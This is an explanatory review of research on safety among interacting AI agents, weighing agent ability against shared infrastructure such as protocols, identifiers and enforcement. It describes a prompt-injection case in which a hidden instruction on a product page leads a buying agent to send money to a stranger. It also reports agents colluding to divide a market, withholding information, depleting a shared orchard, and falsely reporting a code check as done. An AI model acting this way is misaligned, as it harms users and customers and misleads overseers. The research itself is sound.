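# Agent ability or shared infrastructure: two routes to safety among interacting AI agents, and what vehicle-to-vehicle communication shows about them

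## What are the two routes to safety among AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in an open environment, such as buying goods online or writing and running code. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also deals with shops, websites and, increasingly, other agents. Different companies build these agents, and two that meet may share little beyond a language. One route to safety in such a meeting is agent-side competence, which is whatever an agent can do for safety by itself through perceiving, predicting, reasoning about others and cooperating with them. The other is shared infrastructure, the technical systems and protocols outside any single agent that shape how agents interact. A protocol is a set of agreed rules for the form, order and meaning of messages or actions.

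Suppose a café owner in London has an AI agent order a coffee machine from a wholesaler in Chicago, whose own agent handles sales. The buyer's agent asks for delivery by 03/04, meaning 3 April, but the seller's agent reads it as 4 March and adds a surcharge for delivering a month early. A competent agent on either side would notice that the date has two readings and check which one was meant. Shared infrastructure would prevent the problem in advance, with an ordering protocol that accepts dates in only one format so that both agents read them the same way.

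If the seller's agent describes a reconditioned machine as new, the buyer's agent can compare the price with other offers, ask for the serial number, or go elsewhere. But it cannot work out by reasoning who will refund the café owner if the machine turns out to be old. For that it needs something outside itself, such as an agent identifier, a checkable label that shows which agent others are dealing with and can link it to a responsible person or company. An escrow service would help even more, because it holds the payment until the machine arrives and passes inspection.

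A compromised agent is harder to deal with. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, here perhaps the product page. The buyer's agent follows them as if they came from its owner and starts sending the café's money to a stranger. Training can make this rarer. But once an attack succeeds, the attacker controls the agent's skills, and protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a payment system that holds unusual transfers until the owner approves them, or a way to reverse the transfer afterwards. However, the other side may not use the shared infrastructure, while an agent's own caution works against any counterparty from the first day.

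### What agents can share

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the things that agents might share, sorted by three functions. It calls them "agent infrastructure", a term that excludes whatever an agent needs just to run, such as memory or cloud computing.

Attribution ties actions and properties to particular agents, their users or other parties. One example is identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for, say, a legal claim. Attribution also includes certification. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, or how much it may do without human approval, but it is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example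 of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One researcher found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with one another. The date format and the escrow service in the café's order are examples. Another is a separate channel for agent traffic. If a malicious prompt were spreading from agent to agent, a booking site could close that channel without disrupting its human customers.

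Response infrastructure detects and repairs harm after it occurs, for instance through incident reports or rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. But rollbacks cannot undo a physical injury, and if reversal is easy, developers and users have less reason to watch their agents closely.

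Chan and colleagues argue that building better agents is not enough, partly because nobody has yet made agents reliably resistant to attack, so companies will want other assurances before they let agents handle valuable work. Progress in training could weaken that argument. GovAI's *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the research institute's own summary of the work, gives another that would hold however much training improved. Alignment techniques, the methods that make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, do not assure the other party that a human will be held accountable for an illegal order. If a user intends to defraud someone, an agent that obeys the user perfectly does not protect the victim.

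Chan and colleagues compare the division to road safety. If human drivers stand for AI agents, then driver training stands for changes to the agent itself, and traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras stand for infrastructure. They add that the two categories "are often complementary". Drivers still need training in a town with traffic lights. Infrastructure can also improve the agents. A certification system could warn others away from agents without certain safeguards, as web browsers flag sites that lack a secure connection, and this would give developers a reason to add the safeguards. Some infrastructure, such as identifiers and communication protocols, does little until many parties recognise it, but an approval step or a rollback helps even its first user.

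### How agents fail together when each one works

An encounter between AI agents can go wrong even if none of them has been hijacked or badly built. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure by what the agents want and what outsiders want from them. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when others need them to compete.

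The café's misread date is an example of miscoordination, and so is two drivers keeping to different sides of the road. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of the driving case with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result shows how much damage conflicting rules can do between otherwise competent drivers. But it is weak evidence of how often today's agents would clash, because the models are long out of date and the experimenters created the disagreement on purpose.

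Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that could be made better for some party without making anyone else worse off, when the parties' interests partly diverge. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also small nuisances. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which serves the user but leaves other diners without a table. They also cite the GovSim experiment, in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases.

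The evidence for collusion comes from simpler software. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Developers need not intend this outcome, because an algorithm that learns from profits may find that it earns more by not undercutting a rival.

The distinction matters for the choice of route because greater ability does not affect all three failures in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But they warn that more capable agents may produce worse results when the agents' objectives conflict with the outcome people want. Better communication also helps in some cases and not in others. Agents that share a goal can settle most things by having one of them announce a plan, since the leader gains nothing by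 lying and the rest gain nothing by deviating. The wholesaler's agent, however, gains by calling an old machine new, and a faster channel would only deliver the false claim sooner. A good channel between colluding sellers could even be harmful.

Different kinds of infrastructure address different risks. According to Chan and colleagues, communication protocols and commitment devices (mechanisms such as escrow that make a promise binding) mainly address failures to cooperate, while approval steps and rollbacks mainly address misuse and agents that act against their users' wishes. Identifiers can help with both.

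### Conventions that need no channel

Driving on the right does not fit neatly into either route. When two cars meet on a narrow road, each driver must keep left or right, and they pass safely if both make the same choice. Both keeping left works as well as both keeping right, so a driver cannot work out which side to choose by reasoning about the road alone. If each driver independently keeps right with probability *p*, they pass safely with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That probability is 50% when drivers choose either side with equal probability, 82% when nine in ten keep right, and 100% only when everyone follows the same rule.

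A convention supplies the rule, and drivers who have learned it need no radio, identifier or message when they meet. In that respect it looks like agent ability, but it also resembles shared infrastructure because no driver can create it alone. Conventions matter most where agents cannot communicate in time, or where communicating would use too many resources or reveal private information. The café's order could do without a protocol if every agent already wrote dates with the year first, then the month, then the day.

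Zero-shot coordination, the hardest version of this problem, means working together at first meeting, with no joint training or prior agreement. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that agents built on large language models often invented an arbitrary signal and treated it as the natural one, while their partner did the same with the opposite signal. Their proposed remedy is a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that independent developers would all give to their agents. The hand-written version tells agents to avoid any plan that relies on a convention they could swap for another equally good one, such as keeping right instead of left. In a game where a signal that carries no penalty could mean either of two things, an agent that follows the text accepts a penalty to use an unambiguous method instead. This remedy needs very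 little shared infrastructure. Competing companies would have to adopt the same few sentences, but they would not need a common channel or a registry.

### Who leans which way

Few researchers defend one route alone, but the one they favor tends to depend on the kind of failure they study. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for relying on agents' own ability. The paper reports that advances in general-purpose language models were enough to produce the best results so far in two cooperative games with unfamiliar partners, although the field had expected to need new algorithms. However, the players all had the same goal, so the games involve miscoordination but nobody like the dishonest wholesaler. Chirra and colleagues also warn against reading the results as evidence of safe coordination with humans in real settings.

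Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind lean towards infrastructure because they worry about what groups of agents can do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents that pass work to one another, with no single agent having the full range of skills. Making each agent safe would then not be enough. Their plan has four layers. The primary one is the design of the market in which the agents trade, and the others are baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They would separate the market from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check agents' outputs before these take effect outside it.

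*Institutional AI* (2026) takes up the same agenda and proposes to move alignment from the single model to the network of agents, through roles, incentives, observability and accountability. It uses "system-level" for the network, whereas Chan and colleagues use the term for changes to an individual AI system, which is nearly the opposite.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, argues for both routes. It calls for agents with "normative competence", the ability to detect when others sanction a behaviour, work out which behaviour it was, and act differently in future. It also calls for institutions that classify conduct as acceptable or not, in a form AI agents can read and at the speed at which they act. The two depend on each other, because agents cannot follow rules they cannot read, and rulings have no effect on agents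 that cannot recognise them or have no reason to follow them.

### Why cars are a useful precedent

Car makers faced the same choice long before AI agents began to trade. Cars from rival companies constantly meet with no prior contact and have to avoid one another within seconds. They can do so with on-board safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, which rely only on the vehicle's own sensors and computers. They can also communicate by radio, which is called V2V between two vehicles and V2X between a vehicle and anything around it. Sensors cannot detect a car hidden behind a lorry and work badly in severe weather, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent safety, gives these limits as the reason for interest in V2X. A radio can warn of a car that no sensor has detected, but only if that car also has a compatible radio. Industry and governments spent decades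 on both approaches, on the same roads and often to prevent the same crashes, so there is now a record of how each turned out.

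## How well do AI agents coordinate by their own ability?

Zero-shot coordination is the strictest test of what an AI agent can do without shared infrastructure. Researchers pair agents from separate developers or training runs and give both the same reward. The developers may agree beforehand on general principles for building agents, but not on anything specific to the task.

An agent's self-play score comes from games with itself, and its cross-play score comes from games with a partner from another developer or from a separate run of the same method. An agent that scores high in self-play but low in cross-play usually relies on a private code. Suppose one company trains two copies of a driving agent together, and they learn to flash their headlights to mean "you go first". Another company's copies learn to use the same flash to mean "I am going first". Each pair drives perfectly in training,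 where both cars use the same code, so neither company notices that its cars can crash when they meet the other company's.

### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Hayler and colleagues studied this failure in nine small games, of which Cat and Dog is the simplest. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. They share all points. Alice can quit for 1 point, which ends the game. She can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. Or she can remove the wall, which loses them 5 points but lets Bob see the animal. Bob then either quits for half a point or guesses, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

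If both players know that "on" stands for cat, using the light earns 10 points every time. If Bob uses the opposite code, it earns −10. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. If *q* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, using the light earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 75%. Nothing in the rules favours either code, so with a stranger *q* is about 50%. Using the light then earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

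In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted in its reasoning that neither code had any inherent advantage, but it still used the light, with "on" meaning cat. GPT-5.2 treated "on" meaning dog as the natural convention and never considered quitting.

Agents that write programs did no better than agents that choose each move as they play. Hayler and colleagues asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) to write programs that could play either role, and told them to aim for good results with unfamiliar partners. The average scores in four of the games were:

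| Game | What the players need to do | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Play safe when no code exists | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Settle on a code over ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Decide who goes first | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equal codes and a safe move | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

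Ad-Hoc Conventions is a repeated version of Cat and Dog. Revealing the answer in every round would have earned 50 points, so the mixed pairs would have done better without a code. The tunnel, where each turn takes away a point, is based on a real incident in which two Waymo robotaxis met at a narrow passage and each kept yielding to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go when given the chance, but two identical cautious cars get stuck.

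In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the programs found a common code because they all matched letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. Matching in order failed in Cat and Dog because the programs ordered "on" and "off" differently. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they paired cat with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired cat with "off". An agent that read the rules in German might reverse the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

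Agents that shared a model did not always coordinate well either. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with one another and −1.6 with other models' programs, but Claude Opus 4.5's programs conflicted with one another and scored −7.5. GPT-5.2 did worse when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the rest, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

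*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of copies. In most types of one-shot, two-player game, copies of one model that knew they shared an identity scored above the Nash baseline, which is the score at an equilibrium where neither player could gain by changing its choice alone. They did best when they had to pick the same action. The open-weight models fell below the baseline when the players had to pick different actions, as when one must wait for the other at a narrow passage. Team games were harder still, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

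Hayler and colleagues also found no steady gain from more capable models. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while its Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did much worse. Extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because with longer reasoning it more often settled on a convention that it wrongly assumed its partner would share. With more effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of games instead of 0%, and Grok 4.5 in 49% instead of 26%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% of games even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

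With the coordination-friendly definition, the short text that developers would all give to their agents, every mixed pair of move-by-move agents in Cat and Dog scored the safe 5 points. But in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where partners have time to work out a shared code, the definition cut Grok 4.1 Fast's self-play score from 96 to 50, because the agents kept taking the safe option.

### Newer models with time to rehearse

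Some of the same Oxford researchers have since obtained a very different result with newer models. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners. The agents could run and revise their programs, but could test them only against themselves and could not see any other agent's work. Hayler and colleagues' agents had written their programs in one go.

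One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In a kitchen where the players have to agree on a code during play, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218 together, compared with 23 for the best specialised method that earlier researchers had tested there. Programs by different models also worked together, and the best mixed pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest models. In one version of the card game Yokai, where players have to remember cards, the two models' programs averaged 6.5 and 6.9 points with partners from separate runs, while pairs of humans had averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

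Familiarity with the benchmark probably does not explain all of this, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and the agents also did well in two new ones. The chance to revise mattered more. According to its records, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners and tested its program against them, which is a practical way to check whether a program depends on a private code. Greater capability can also hurt coordination. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models produced programs with a wider gap between self-play and cross-play, because better programmers are also better at inventing private codes unless the task is to avoid them.

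These results supersede Hayler and colleagues' conclusion about agents that write programs, at least for the most capable models. Weaker models still scored lower. The evidence on agents that decide move by move is less clear. Hayler and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 in Cat and Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in that game, although it beat every earlier method in Overcooked V2 when it had two hours to prepare. An agent that meets an unfamiliar seller partway through an order rarely has a simulator or that much time to prepare.

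Rehearsal also cannot reveal a convention that a group of people has simply chosen. In Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from one another, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with a bot that follows a written set of human conventions, compared with 21.1 when the bot plays with itself. When the conventions were supplied in writing, the programs reached 20.3.

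### When helping costs nothing

In the games so far, whatever helps one player helps the other. In an office, a colleague who forwards a document often gains nothing from it, but forwarding it takes almost no effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether AI agents help one another in that situation when instructed to.

Ten agents running the same model work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each starts with different pieces of information and always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can make as many requests as they like, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Revenue goes to the agent that submits a task, so an agent neither gains nor loses revenue by sending information. But every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.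 A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits at once completes 204 tasks.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that maximum. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, general ability, measured by users' votes on the Chatbot Arena website, had almost no correlation with the result (*r* = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

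Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one condition, software sent every request an agent needed to make, and the agent only had to answer others and submit its tasks, so a poor result would point to withholding. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so a poor result would point to incompetence in asking or submitting. They then tried three remedies on the original set-up. The first was an explicit instruction to request all missing pieces, send whatever others asked for and submit finished tasks at once. The second was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece sent. The third was to hide other agents' earnings, public notices and the agent's own earlier private notes.

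In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of the maximum, and the last three are changes from the baseline in the number of completed tasks.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit instruction | Bonus | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% | −15% |
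| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% | +114% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but held information back. The case is strongest for o3, which did almost perfectly once software answered its requests and nearly tripled its output with the bonus. A phrase search of the agents' private notes found talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and bargaining could only slow the group down.

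The diagnosis is less certain for the other two models, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. At baseline, o3-mini truthfully answered 95% of requests, which hardly looks like withholding. Its output fell by two thirds when software took over its requests. In that condition it also failed to submit about four in ten of the tasks for which it held every piece, so part of the shortfall is unrelated to sharing. GPT-5-mini, which was diagnosed as unwilling, improved more with clear instructions than with the bonus.

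None of the remedies worked for every model. Hiding information helped the weakest model most but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's results, perhaps because it had used the public signals to track progress. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only 100 of the 204 possible tasks. All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is a poor guide to current agents. Newer models could also overturn the broader claim that capability does not predict cooperation, since it rests on these eight alone.

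### Two programmers and one codebase

On longer projects, agents must also keep track of what their partners have done. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add, which are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. In one example, one agent makes images editable in the code that saves them, while the other adds backups to that same code. Each agent works on a separate copy and cannot see the other's, but they can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features.

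Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Khatua and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success between pairs of agents that could message each other and pairs that could not, even though agents used up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, where both agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the others. But code that merges without conflicts can still fail. In one failed task, the agents had successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

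Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into gaps in expectation, commitment and communication. Expectation made up 42%, where an agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Commitment made up 32%. For instance, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as not answering a direct question about which approach to take. These shares come from a small sample and depend on the researchers' judgement, since causes are harder to label than symptoms.

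The researchers suspect that training causes part of the problem. Developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent also cannot check a partner's report about code on another machine. In the successful attempts, agents often limited the damage by making specific promises, such as assigning exact ranges of lines to each agent.

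A later test suggests that the penalty for working in pairs has shrunk. In May 2026 the CooperBench (2026) project reran the tasks with GPT-5.5. Pairs passed 51% and a single agent passed 56%, a difference that chance could explain. These pairs could exchange code through git, a standard tool for sharing and merging changes, and the earlier pairs could not, so the improvement cannot be credited to the model alone. Git also caused a new failure in 32% of the pairs, where both agents ended up with identical code, usually because each had copied the other's work and one feature had disappeared. With the same model but a lead agent and a shared task list added, the pass rate rose to 61%.

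Other tests from mid-2026 had mixed results. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separates the loss caused by combining scattered information, which a lone agent also has to do, from the loss caused by coordinating with a partner. Across eleven models, coordination accounted for 80–86% of the total loss from working together. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams in simulated physical tasks, the average success rate fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable as teams grew, while one small open-weight model dropped from 17% to 8%.

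A second agent can also help. *MECoBench* (2026), another test in simulated physical environments, found that most models did better with a partner when each agent could also work alone, and that weak and middling models gained most. This is consistent with the programming results, because agents that can work independently lose little when they misunderstand each other, whereas two agents editing the same function can ruin both features.

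### Groups of humans and groups of agents

Even a team that coordinates well may fail to cooperate when something goes wrong. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares how groups of humans and groups of GPT-4 agents cope with disruption. The players gather apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. Each player aims to collect as many apples as possible, so everyone has a reason to pick too many. Every game also includes a program that harvests without restraint, and at one to three points the researchers remove each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%.

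The resilience score compares four measures with a common baseline without disruption: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players share the harvest, and how regularly each player eats. A score of 1 matches the baseline. The score combines the four measures in a harmonic mean, so a collapse in one lowers it even if the others do not fall.

Humans scored higher than the agents across the disruption settings. Communication made only a modest difference to the humans, because they already coped well without it, but it mattered much more to the agents. The agents' score fell sharply as disruptions became more severe when they could not exchange messages, but held up in several of the intermediate settings when they could. Unlike the pairs of programmers, these agents benefited from being able to communicate, perhaps because it is useful in an orchard just to know how many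 apples are left. Most messages from both humans and agents shared this kind of information, and few proposed or settled an agreement.

The agents also tended to take the last apples, and they consistently used up the orchard. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore ran a longer version, with four times as many steps and slower regrowth, only with humans. The humans kept about 60% of the trees.

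This comparison is the most likely to be out of date, because GPT-4 is several generations old. It also received the orchard as a written description while the humans saw it on a screen, so some of its mistakes may have been mistakes of perception. The Yokai scores show that programs written by current models can already beat the average of human pairs when both players have the same goal. They don't show whether current agents would leave the last apple when taking it would benefit them.

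## What changes when the rules and channels around agents change?

Researchers can measure what shared infrastructure adds by keeping the agents the same and changing what surrounds them, for example by adding a message channel, a rule or a penalty. The effect ranges from fixing the problem completely to changing almost nothing, depending on why the agents were failing.

### Five agents and five forks

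A deadlock occurs when each party holds something that another needs and nobody lets go. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1960s through a puzzle about philosophers at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) put five copies of one language model in the philosophers' seats. On each turn, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait, and all five chose at the same time. An agent that got both forks ate immediately and returned them.

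Suppose all five agents pick up the fork on their left first. Each then needs the fork on its right, which its neighbour is holding. If all five put their forks down together and then reach left again, they are stuck again. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to reason alike.

With no messages and standard instructions, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. A program that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%, because random moves rarely coincide. A game counted as a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and no agent had two, even if the agents might have recovered later.

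Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst:

| Condition | Games with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Rule: even seats take the right fork first, odd seats the left | 0% |
| Rule: sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork | 0% |
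| Instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
| Ten agents instead of five, no messages | 10% |

The three changes that brought deadlock near zero were more rounds of messages, a rule in the agents' instructions, and a larger table.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari think one round of messages failed because all five agents write before they have read anything. If they all announce the left fork, each learns that there is a problem but not who should give way, and if they all switch to the right fork, they deadlock again. With three rounds, agents can respond to one another's plans and settle on different roles, so that some eat while others wait. This interpretation fits the finding that agents in the three-round games did what they had announced 76% of the time. The talking took four to five times as many calls to the model for about four times as many meals.

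The seating rule works without messages between agents. If the seats are numbered 0 to 4, agents 0 and 1 both reach for the fork between them, agents 2 and 3 do the same, and agent 4 reaches for a fork that nobody else wants yet. One agent in each pair gets nothing and waits. Two forks are left on the table, so two of the three agents holding a fork can pick up a second and eat. But the rule works only because the experimenters had given every agent a number. Agents that meet on the internet would need another source of order, perhaps an agent identifier.

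Enlarging the table from five agents to ten reduces deadlock in a different way. A deadlock requires every fork to be in a different agent's hand, which is less likely with more agents. The random program's deadlock rate also fell, from 13% to 0%, so the agents had not become better at coordinating.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides the outcome, but their results suggest that capability matters too. Under identical conditions the five models ranged from 25% to 90%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly stopped deadlocking when its instructions asked it to predict its neighbours' moves and avoid a clash. The instructions didn't say which fork to take, so the model could already reason its way out but did not do so unprompted. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the longer message exchanges and the changed instructions only on this model, with 20 games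 per condition, and a result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

### A market with a referee

Deadlock hurts all the agents, so they all have reason to accept a way out, whereas colluding sellers do not, because they profit at their customers' expense. *Institutional AI* tests its proposal on such sellers in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price. Two AI agents each run a firm, and both firms can make the same two products. The agents choose quantities simultaneously each round and can see past quantities, prices and market shares, but cannot send messages.

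The figures from an earlier study, which the experiment set out to replicate, show why firms might divide a market. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete in both products, each choosing its best response to the other, each earns about 1,444 a round and customers pay about 63 a unit. If each makes only its cheaper product, each earns 1,800 and the price rises to 70. Either firm could make an extra 200 in one round by entering the other's market, but if its rival did the same, both would fall back towards 1,444. Two agents that pursue only profit can therefore divide the market without discussing it.

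The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a ban on colluding, dividing the market and holding back output. The third used a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), the permitted moves between them, and what triggers each move.

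A program called the Oracle detects violations by comparing public market data with fixed thresholds, such as one for how far a firm has specialised in one product. It contains no language model. A second program, the Controller, punishes violations and can impose only the penalties listed in the graph. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a suspended firm cannot sell anything for several rounds. Firms can recover their standing, for instance by spreading their output over both products for a few rounds. Before each round, every firm receives a notice of its own standing and its rival's.

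For the penalties to deter a firm that cares only about money, they must satisfy

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, *S* is the cost of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In the example, the gain is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 a round. A 35% fine takes 630, so it removes the incentive if it follows at least 56% of colluding rounds. A 100% fine needs to follow only 20% of them.

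Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the governance graph. The graph reduced average collusion in all six model pairings, whereas the ban had no consistent effect and made pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents collude more. The ban may have been easy to ignore because the same instructions told each agent to maximise its long-run profit.

Publishing the rules was not enough to make the agents comply from the start. The programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and intervened in 81 of the 90 governed runs.

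The measure of collusion is also biased in the graph's favour. It combines how far each firm specialises with how concentrated the sales of each product are, both compared with a competitive market. The Oracle monitors the same two things, and its notices advised firms to diversify. Two firms could therefore have improved their score by splitting both products evenly while still keeping output low and prices high. Total profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, which suggests more competition, but some of that drop may come from the fines.

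Enforcement would be harder in real markets. The Oracle receives every firm's output and market share after each round. Its designers knew the demand and the costs, so they could calculate what competition would look like and set the thresholds accordingly. Regulators seldom know either, and a firm may specialise simply because it is good at making one thing. The Controller can also fine a firm immediately and without appeal, and the firm cannot return under another name. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that a two-firm market leaves out much of real competition, and that agents may learn to stay just inside the thresholds.

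### One word before the hunt

When agents would all gain from cooperating, a much smaller change can be enough. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses the stag hunt, in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

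The stag is worth more points but is risky to hunt. If a player thinks that each of the other three will hunt it with probability *p*, independently, then hunting it earns 10*p*³ points on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above about 67%. Groups of four different models never cooperated when they had to choose in silence. When each player could first broadcast a single word, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups with two pairs of models from the same family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

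One word works here because nobody gains by lying. A player that promises to hunt the stag and then takes a hare gets 3 points instead of 10. It also helps that the hunters all have to do the same thing and can all see which thing is best. The philosophers at the table had to do different things, and nothing indicated who should do which, so a single round of messages gave them little useful information. Part of the gain may have come from the instructions, which told players to send a word that would help them coordinate. The models are also old by now. Madmoun and Lahlou got the same pattern from GPT-4o and o1-preview, but these have long been superseded too.

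The same channel lowered payoffs in a game where the players' interests conflicted. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token it put in. Players could then spend a token to take three from someone else. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of tokens but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5.

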